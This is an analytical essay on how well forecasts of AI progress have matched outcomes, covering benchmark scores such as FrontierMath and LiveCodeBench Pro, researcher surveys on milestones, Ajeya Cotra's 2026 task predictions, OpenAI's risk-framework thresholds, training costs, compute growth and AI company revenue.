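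The experts' median was too low by 0.42 in log-odds, although they answered about half a year later than the AI Digest's respondents. They expected progress to be at least as fast. Their median implied a rise of 0.65 from the listed 19% in well under a year, while the AI Digest's median implied a rise of 0.75 from o3's announced 24% in a full year. The AI Digest's respondents did better largely because they started from a higher number, which was probably inflated.

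### A benchmark with broken problems

The panel's later forecasts look much worse. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviews 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own as a member of LEAP. It reports a best FrontierMath score of 94% by September 2026, while the experts' median forecast for the end of 2027 was 55%. Taken at face value, that is a miss of 2.55 in log-odds, larger than the Hypermind crowd's miss of 2.15 on MATH two years ahead.

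But Epoch AI had changed the test in the meantime. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed five, leaving 295, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. All scores rose, according to a news site's summary, backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

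Todd's 94% is therefore almost certainly a score on the corrected problems, but LEAP's rules require the original ones. If the problems change, the Forecasting Research Institute is supposed to commission tests on the April 2025 version.

That rule could reverse the assessment of the experts' forecasts. Suppose that the original benchmark marked correct solutions to faulty problems as wrong. A model that solves 94% of the corrected problems would score about 63% on the originals if a third of them were faulty, and 54% if all 128 corrected or removed problems were faulty. The experts' 55% for 2027 would look very accurate, and their 75% for 2030 would be impossible to reach. They would deserve little credit, because they didn't know that the benchmark had faulty problems. Their medians were much too low as forecasts of what models could do in mathematics.

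The errors also make the AI Digest's near-perfect forecast less impressive. On the corrected problems, the best score at the end of 2025 would probably have been higher than 40.7%. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected the score to be clearly above 50%, thought even 75% was reasonable, and later looked for mistakes in that reasoning. The broken problems may partly explain why the actual score was lower.

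Todd also misdates his own LEAP forecast for FrontierMath. He lists it as 32% by the end of 2026, but the panel's question only had deadlines of 1 January 2026, 2028 and 2031. His 32% was probably for 1 January 2026, especially as it's only a point above the experts' median for that date. If so, it was about nine points too low rather than more than sixty.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

The panel's forecast for a coding benchmark was out of date within weeks. LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33%, five years earlier than forecast. The problems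 change over time, but the question counts the best score on any set, so the final result can't be below 33%.

The five-year gap exaggerates the error, because the set had only 15 hard problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no model had solved before. A model that can typically solve a fifth of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time. Because only the record score counts, every new model is another chance for a lucky one. The experts' forecast of 14%, about two problems, was too low, but such a small test can't show that they were wrong by five years.

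Todd instead reports 53% by the end of 2025, compared with his own forecast of 23% for the end of 2026. His 53% could be eight out of 15 on some set of hard problems. But it's also the best model's score on the medium-difficulty problems when the benchmark came out in 2025, so he may have mixed up the two levels. The institute's 33% is the safer number, and it already shows that both his forecast and the experts' were too low.

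### Why were the longer forecasts so low?

The AI Digest asked about a single year, while LEAP's experts had to judge how long fast progress would last. They expected progress to slow, with their median FrontierMath forecasts rising by 0.65 in log-odds by the end of 2025, then by 0.5 a year through 2027 and 0.3 a year after that.

Todd blames some of his own low forecasts on thinking in percentage points. He hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, and had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. The same mistake makes forecasts too low by even more points in the middle of the curve, where scores rise fastest. FrontierMath was at 19% when the experts answered, so if capability kept rising steadily, its fastest gains were still to come.

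However, linear extrapolation doesn't explain the panel's forecasts for 2027. The best FrontierMath score had risen from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. Extending that line gives 34% for the end of 2025, close to the experts' 31%, but 77% for the end of 2027, far above their 55%. They must have expected the score to rise by fewer percentage points per year than it had been rising.

The forecasters' written reasons fit this. Those with low forecasts often thought the fastest progress was over, which would be plausible at a score of 19% only if the ceiling were very low. Some doubted that language models could do creative mathematics, and others doubted that AI companies would care enough about the benchmark to keep improving on it. Those with high forecasts pointed out that answers in mathematics are easy to check, which makes it easy to train models on them.

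The experts had some reason to distrust the curve. Extending the same two scores in log-odds would have helped most for 2027, but it gives about 77% for the end of 2025, eight months into the forecast, which is nearly double the actual result. Todd describes a similar difficulty. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the earlier one, while progress stayed on the faster trend.

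Who makes a forecast seems to matter less than how far ahead they have to look. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Within LEAP, computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy specialists and superforecasters all gave similar forecasts. Only the public differed, with a median FrontierMath forecast 17 points below the experts' for 2027 and 25 points below for 2030. The AI Digest's survey had no benchmark questions about 2027, and its respondents might have done just as badly on them.

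### The forecasts for 2026

Cotra's forecasts from January 2026 were much bolder than the panel's. She calculated that her forecast of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, then lowered this to perhaps 80% because progress would probably slow near the ceiling. Models reached 94% by September, so 80% was too low by 1.4 in log-odds. But she was forecasting the original problems, on which a score of 80% may have been impossible.

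The index itself was closer to her forecast. Epoch AI's *AI in math* shows that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September with 166 and scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone. So a forecast of the average can be nearly right even when mathematics scores are higher than the average.

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project also ran a survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its questions cover benchmark scores, company revenue, public opinion and uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. All four groups of questions were still unresolved in early December because they cover the whole of 2026. Some benchmark records may already have passed people's forecasts, while revenue and public opinion can still rise or fall.

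## How well have people dated first achievements and danger thresholds?

People forecasting when AI will first solve a famous maths problem often have no trend to extend and, unlike people forecasting a benchmark, no current score to start from. On this kind of question, AI researchers have been wrong by decades, while some heads of AI companies have expected achievements too soon.

### How researchers date milestones

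In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The first survey had 352 respondents, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the third had 2,778.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which each respondent estimated when AI could feasibly do four tasks from a list of 39. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year if it wanted to. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of feasibility would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the roughly 250 curves for each task.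 The survey's headline date for a task is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. For example, averaging the curves gives sceptics a lot of influence. If a tenth of respondents think a task will never be feasible, the average probability among the rest must reach 56% before the survey's curve reaches 50%.

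The survey also asks about two much broader milestones. The first is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second is when they can do the same for every occupation.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
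| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The two milestones should have similar dates, since occupations consist of tasks, but in 2023 the 50% dates were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents dated the automation of particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they dated the automation of all occupations, which may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

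The format of the answers also affects the dates people give. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The survey also asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. Extending those answers in a straight line gave a median of 19 years.

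AI Impacts had tried to prevent misunderstandings by asking test respondents to think aloud, so careless wording probably isn't the cause. People don't seem to have a settled date in mind. The problem can be far worse for remote risks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

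Researchers' forecast for when AI could do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for individual tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Compared with 2016, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, so later respondents apparently thought the 2016 researchers had expected too much progress on many specific tasks.

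Opinions about what AI could already do may have distorted these comparisons. The organisers kept tasks in the survey even if they thought AI had already done them, and the survey's dates are always in the future. In 2023 the tasks still included writing simple Python code to sort a list, which GPT-4 could already do.

### A famous maths problem

In the 2023 survey, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues list the other six:

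| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a machine-learning study | 12 | 2035 |
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Do a machine-learning study and write the paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing open maths problem | 27 | 2050 |

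The survey's examples for the last task were the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median was about 2054, according to Todd. The expected date had moved later during a year of rapid AI progress, though a difference of a few years may only be noise.

In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The median forecast, from a survey less than two years old, was therefore about 28 years too late. The true error is probably slightly larger, because the survey counts a task as feasible up to a year before a lab does it.

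The researchers may have given success by 2026 some chance, since 2054 was only their median. But people who gave explicit short-term probabilities also did badly. Todd, who expected faster AI progress than most forecasters, gave a 7% chance of success by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the achievement, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

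The researchers also got the order wrong. They expected AI to wire a house five years before it could routinely prove publishable theorems and ten years before it could solve a famous open problem. The maths came first, and AI still can't wire a house.

The choice of respondents doesn't explain such a large error. Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 answered, but Grace and colleagues found that heavily cited researchers gave similar dates to everyone else for when machines would outperform humans at all tasks. People who had studied in Asia were slightly underrepresented and expected that milestone 11 years sooner than others did, so a more representative sample would have moved the forecast earlier, but by far less than 28 years.

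A better explanation may be that a first achievement is the best result of many attempts. The survey question covered a list of famous problems, and AI had to solve only one. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and the chances are independent, it has a 63% chance of solving at least one. Researchers who considered one problem at a time, and correctly thought AI would probably fail at it, would have dated the first success much too late.

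In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts describes the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that many informed guesses are often better than one official's unstated guess. That is a fair reason to ask researchers, but it doesn't make their dates safe to use as deadlines. A government that had taken 2054 literally would have expected three decades to prepare.

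### Olympiad gold

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts had given it 8.6%.

Both groups were more surprised by the olympiad result than by any of the tournament's three benchmark results. This fits the idea that single events are harder to forecast than scores, although one event is weak evidence. The olympiad also came a year or more after the benchmark results, so forecasters had to look further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that, across all four results, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

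On another yes-or-no question, due to resolve in 2030, the tournament's forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%, and the experts' estimate was also several times higher on the olympiad question. But the answer depends on Bostrom's opinion, so even a forecaster who knew exactly what AI would be able to do in 2030 could get it wrong.

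### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier one by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She reviewed all ten on Planned Obsolescence in August, with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status on 13 August | Task with a 20% chance | Status on 13 August |
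|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done, but possible by December |
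| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference would publish | Arguably done |

AI progress in maths was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts. In 2025, the gold-medal models all failed the olympiad's sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. In July 2026, several AI systems got full marks. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed the results. Cotra had thought this kind of success was unlikely in 2026, but it came within seven months.

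She judged logistics and video to be roughly on track, and the two game categories a bit ahead. Overall, she thought AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and three or four by mid-August if progress were steady. The actual number was three or four, depending on whether the maths paper counts, so the count alone doesn't show faster progress. Her impression must rest partly on how easily AI passed some tests and how close it was to passing others.

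The maths paper forecast is hard to grade because it specified a whole paper. When she announced that AI had beaten it, several people replied that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write a paper without help. She had mainly been thinking about the mathematics, so she decided that AI had met the forecast in spirit. A stricter judge could reasonably have disagreed and counted the forecast as still open rather than too low.

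All the abilities needed to organise a birthday party seem to exist, but Cotra found no documented case of an AI doing it from start to finish. One of her AI helpers answered that it had probably happened without anyone publishing it, and the other answered that it hadn't. She suspected that agents might manage it if somebody set them up carefully enough, but that nobody wants to spend that much effort and money on a child's party. The AI Impacts survey avoids this problem because its questions are about what a lab could do if it chose to, but then nobody can be sure when a lab first becomes able to do it.

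She was confident that no AI had organised a wedding, since people would pay for that service and she would have heard about it. She blamed agents' lack of reliability and judgement. A wedding planner gets one attempt, and nearly everything has to go right. An agent that handles each of 50 steps correctly 98% of the time would complete all 50 only 36% of the time. An agent working on an open maths problem, by contrast, can fail thousands of times without doing harm, and a computer can often check the one attempt that works.

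Cotra warned that her tasks may give too favourable a picture, because she chose them partly for being easy to specify and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Still, several people whose opinions she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were somewhat too bullish, but by August the forecasts looked slightly too cautious.

### Achievements that came late

The best-known forecasts of achievements include many that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, five of which it had graded by September 2026. Only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal by 2025 had come true. The four misses were:

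- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete
- Elon Musk, on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

One success in five is a poor record, but the website covers the most attention-grabbing public predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Todd thinks company leaders have done better, and were only a little too optimistic about the past 18 months. He thinks anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

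Both assessments could be right. A prediction that comes true three months late is a miss on a yes-or-no scorecard, just like one that never comes true, but measured in time it would be more accurate than nearly all the researchers' forecasts about maths. The size of a miss isn't known until the event happens, though. Musk's prediction is less than a year late so far, and the event could happen in a month or in decades.

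Unlike the maths forecasts, the leaders' predictions also depended on adoption. For agents to join the workforce, companies have to buy them, trust them and reorganise work around them. Part of the leaders' optimism may therefore have been about how quickly people would adopt AI, rather than about what it could do.

### Danger thresholds

Some yes-or-no forecasts matter directly for safety because they concern when a model becomes dangerous. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 included four such questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. Under the 2023 version of the framework, OpenAI rated models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by one level during 2025.

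| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The median forecasts for the three resolved questions add up to 1.55, which implied that one or two ratings would rise, and all three did. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But three questions are too few to show much. The forecasts implied a 12% chance that all three ratings would rise if the questions were independent, and as much as 30% if they were closely linked.

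The worst forecast was for the most dangerous threshold. A model could reach the high level for weapons either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wanted to create a known one. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also expected models to be of little use to beginners, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the criterion for helping them. Respondents who concentrated on the harder route would have put the probability too low, since either was enough.

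Most of the respondents saw a substantial risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, but that didn't push their forecast up. Their median for the weapons threshold was only 30%. Epoch AI cites a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study in which superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake, drastically underestimating how much AI could help people with dangerous biology.

Respondents also had to guess how OpenAI would behave. Some thought the company would avoid reporting higher risks, just as some had expected labs to withhold high scores on the Cybench hacking test. Epoch AI thinks this may have lowered the weapons forecast a little. It can't be the main reason that forecast was low, because OpenAI would have had the same motive in cybersecurity and autonomy, where the forecasts were much higher.

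The answers to all these questions depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' abilities, because OpenAI wrote the definitions and decided when a model had met them. The definition for weapons required "meaningfully improved assistance" but gave no number, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results met it. A company might declare a high risk before it is sure, out of caution, or wait because it is worried about bad publicity, so the declaration can come before or after the danger becomes real.

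A company can also withdraw the threshold a forecast depends on. The median respondent had given a 40% chance that models would reach the high level for persuasion in OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The question therefore could not be resolved, regardless of whether models became more persuasive that year.

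## Have forecasts of compute, cost and revenue been more accurate?

Compute and money ought to be easier to forecast than danger thresholds or famous proofs. They reflect the combined decisions of many people, forecasters can start from a current value, and growth has been fairly steady for years. Some forecasts have been very good, but others have been wrong by almost a factor of ten, mostly because forecasters expected growth to slow and it didn't.

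### The Metaculus tournament

The tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same crowd predicted several kinds of quantity. Its 111 questions had deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023.

| Kind of question | Example | What the crowd expected |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Too little progress |
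| Compute | Total power of the TOP500 supercomputers | Too much progress |
| Research output | Number of new papers in a subfield | Too much growth |
| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too much growth, possibly by chance |

This pattern concerns the direction of the errors, and an unbiased forecast can still be far off. The crowd's biggest misses included questions about compute, economic indicators and some benchmarks. Open Philanthropy found that when the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were well calibrated, four times as many outcomes would fall between those percentiles as below the 10th. None of the biggest misses seemed to come from a paper published the day before a deadline, unlike the miss on MATH, which came from the Minerva paper.

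The crowd's average log score was 0.701, far below the site's usual level, and about 30% of its forecasts scored no better than a blind guess. In 2019 and 2020, Metaculus had put an earlier set of AI questions to top forecasters from the site and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.766, which means they placed nearly three times as much probability density on the right answers as the crowd did, but only 11 numerical questions had resolved.

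Questions due in about two years scored no worse than questions due within one, although lead time mattered a lot for the FrontierMath forecasts. This may be because the log score compares the crowd with a blind guess over the permitted range. If the question writers allowed wider ranges for later dates, a larger error could earn the same score.

The tournament doesn't show that people overestimate AI compute. Several of its compute questions were about the TOP500 list, whose machines do little AI work. Its questions about paper counts covered periods as short as six months, so the answers may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after, so they missed the investment boom that followed. Other forecasters mostly underestimated spending on AI training itself.

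### The cost of the largest training run

In 2022, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave a median forecast that developers would spend $35 million on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares this with Ajeya Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025. Cotra used that forecast in a 2020 report on when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

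The superforecasters' figure was probably already too low when they submitted it. They could update it until 31 October 2022, and, as Hadshar points out, Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train that August. But OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4 until March 2023, and outsiders didn't know how much it was spending.

Epoch AI puts the cost of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at $490 million. That is 9.8 times the cost of GPT-4 after 35 months, or growth by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, the misses convert into time as follows:

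| Forecaster | Target date | Forecast | Estimated cost | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | End of 2024 | $35 million | About $310 million | 2.8 years behind |
| XPT experts | End of 2024 | $60 million | About $310 million | 2.1 years behind |
| Cotra | 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | 0.9 years ahead |

The $310 million figure is based on the assumption that costs rose steadily between GPT-4 and Grok 4. The largest training run of 2024 may have cost less, but GPT-4 had already passed the superforecasters' figure of $35 million, 28 months before their deadline. Cotra's forecast was in 2020 dollars. Adjusting for inflation raises it by about a quarter, which puts her 1.2 years ahead.

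Unreleased training runs could change how accurate Cotra's forecast looks. She expected the most expensive run to be unreleased and to cost two to eight times as much as the largest public one. If somebody secretly spent twice the cost of Grok 4 on a run in 2025, her forecast was close to right, but if they spent eight times the cost, she was well over a year too cautious. Hidden runs could only increase the superforecasters' error.

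Dario Amodei of Anthropic seems to have overestimated how fast training costs would rise. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites his prediction that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. But in Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive known run cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4.

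Part of that gap may come from different definitions of cost. Epoch AI counts the depreciation of the chips during a training run and the energy they use, while a company that buys a cluster for one run pays the full price up front. Using its measure, Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which is still possible.

The tournament's forecasters mostly gave reasons why growth in training costs would stop. Some believed that these costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth of models, or a shortage of data to keep models small. Forecasters with lower estimates typically multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Those with higher estimates followed Cotra in expecting fast growth until spending reached some limit, such as technology companies' budgets.

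The superforecasters' predictions for later years were even more cautious, implying that the cost of the largest run would double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. At that pace, a cost of $35 million would not grow to that of Grok 4 until 2056. Epoch AI had assumed from past growth that costs would rise 34% to 91% a year. Even that was too low for this period, since costs rose about 120% a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

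These errors affected other forecasts. When Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, its median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The slow growth in spending that the superforecasters predicted contributed most to the change.

The superforecasters also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. Their median for 2024 was less than a fifth of Cotra's figure for 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of the actual value had passed both by 2023. Because this quantity grows slowly, a fivefold miss is an error of about four years. Some of the difference from Cotra arose because the tournament asked about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big buyers get. But some forecasters had also started from old data and predicted future prices that were higher than current ones.

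### Which trend to extend

Extending the trend in costs would have beaten the superforecasters, but the result depends heavily on the trend chosen. In 2018, OpenAI's blog post *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling roughly every three and a half months, or more than tenfold a year. Later analyses with more data put the doubling time at about six months. Epoch AI currently estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

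If compute had grown fivefold a year from 2018 to 2025, a forecast of tenfold annual growth would have been 128 times too high by the end. That error equals about three years of growth at the actual rate. The forecaster would have seen the problem by working out the cost. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, tenfold growth in compute requires spending to grow 6.7-fold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $1 million would cost about $90 billion six years later.

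It has become harder to tell whether the largest training runs are still growing fivefold a year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people who had expected more from such a large model. The record still rose that July, when xAI released Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, more than eight times as large.

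Developers may really have stopped making their largest training runs bigger and used their compute for other things. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve customers. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

There may also be larger training runs whose size outsiders don't know. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for a rough list of large models, but they can't be used to test whether compute is still on trend, because they assume that the usual relationship between compute and scores still holds.

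Even a correct trend can slow when it reaches a limit that forecasters already know about. Training runs have been getting longer, which Epoch AI says has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, and on current trends the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale disappeared, compute would grow just under threefold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up for this by using more chips at once.

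### What outsiders can see in advance

The industry's total compute is easier to follow than any single training run, because companies order chips and start building data centres long before they use them. *Largest AI Data Center* finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year, based on ten past record-holders. It also lists five future record-holders, so a forecaster who knows about them can rely partly on construction schedules.

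Contracts show planned spending on computing even further ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes a regulatory filing in which Anthropic listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing. The company expects about half of the cost to fall due by the end of 2030. Forecasters have no comparable document for predicting the best score on a new maths benchmark four years ahead.

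Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to one of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million for the five leading developers, including 1.7 million for OpenAI, 17 times as much as OpenAI had two years earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equal to another 2 million, according to the same page.

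Spending has risen with it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital spending on AI would reach nearly $700 billion that year. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee correctly predicted that total capital spending at big technology companies would exceed $500 billion, but also assumed that it would grow more slowly than in 2025.

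A lack of money could eventually stop the trend. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or use savings to keep increasing spending at that pace. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's building plans and concluded that financing probably wouldn't be the immediate obstacle.

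Outsiders know much less about how companies divide their chips. Google doesn't reveal how much of its supply goes to Google DeepMind, so Epoch AI's 90% range for the lab at the end of 2025 is wide, at 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Forecasts for a single lab are therefore harder to check than forecasts of the industry's total, which can be checked fairly well, because even a lab's past compute can be uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

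### Revenue in 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest's survey appear to have forecast revenue less accurately than most of the benchmarks. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was almost twice the median forecast, which Epoch AI called the survey's most striking result.

The survey gave respondents an outdated starting point. It listed revenue of $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the listed figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, so the starting point could explain nearly half of the error.

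| Forecast for December 2025 | Annualised revenue | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| No change from the end of 2024 | $6.4 billion | 12.0 |
| Survey median | $16 billion | 4.9 |
| Cotra | $17 billion | 4.5 |
| Growth at the 2024 rate | $19.8 billion | 3.3 |
| **Result** | **$30.4 billion** | |

The last column uses the 2025 growth rate, which was 4.75-fold. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives a 2024 growth rate of 3.1-fold, covering only OpenAI and Anthropic. Because growth sped up, even a forecaster who started from the right figure and correctly extended the earlier trend would have been too low. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple.

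Confusion about the question probably mattered less. The question asked for annualised revenue, which is much higher than the year's total when a company is growing fast, but only two of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts were clearly thinking of the year's total. Cotra made the same mistake, as she explained on Planned Obsolescence, but she had probably multiplied the survey's starting figure by her expected growth, in which case the mistake didn't affect her forecast.

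Thirteen people also answered the question on Metaculus, where the crowd's estimate reached $29.9 billion. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) stayed open until the last day of 2025, so these forecasters could update as the companies' revenue grew. Their accuracy therefore isn't comparable with that of people who had to answer a year ahead.

The revenue forecast looks better when its error is measured in months rather than dollars. It was 4.9 months behind, while the same respondents were seven months behind on Cybench and seven months ahead on SWE-bench Verified. Revenue grew so quickly that an error of almost a factor of two amounted to less than half a year.

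The respondents instead overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The result was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Combining many people's answers in a national poll did not make the result easy to forecast.

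### Revenue in 2026

Cotra's median forecast for the three companies in December 2026 was $110 billion, and it has held up well so far. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, and OpenAI's at about $50 billion a year at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Together they come to about $131 billion, excluding xAI, with a month left. The final result will probably be somewhat above Cotra's median and well inside her range of $60 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $105 billion by August, so her median was about four months too late.

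Cotra described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the 2025 figure. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion. The increase so far is 4.3-fold, between the two.

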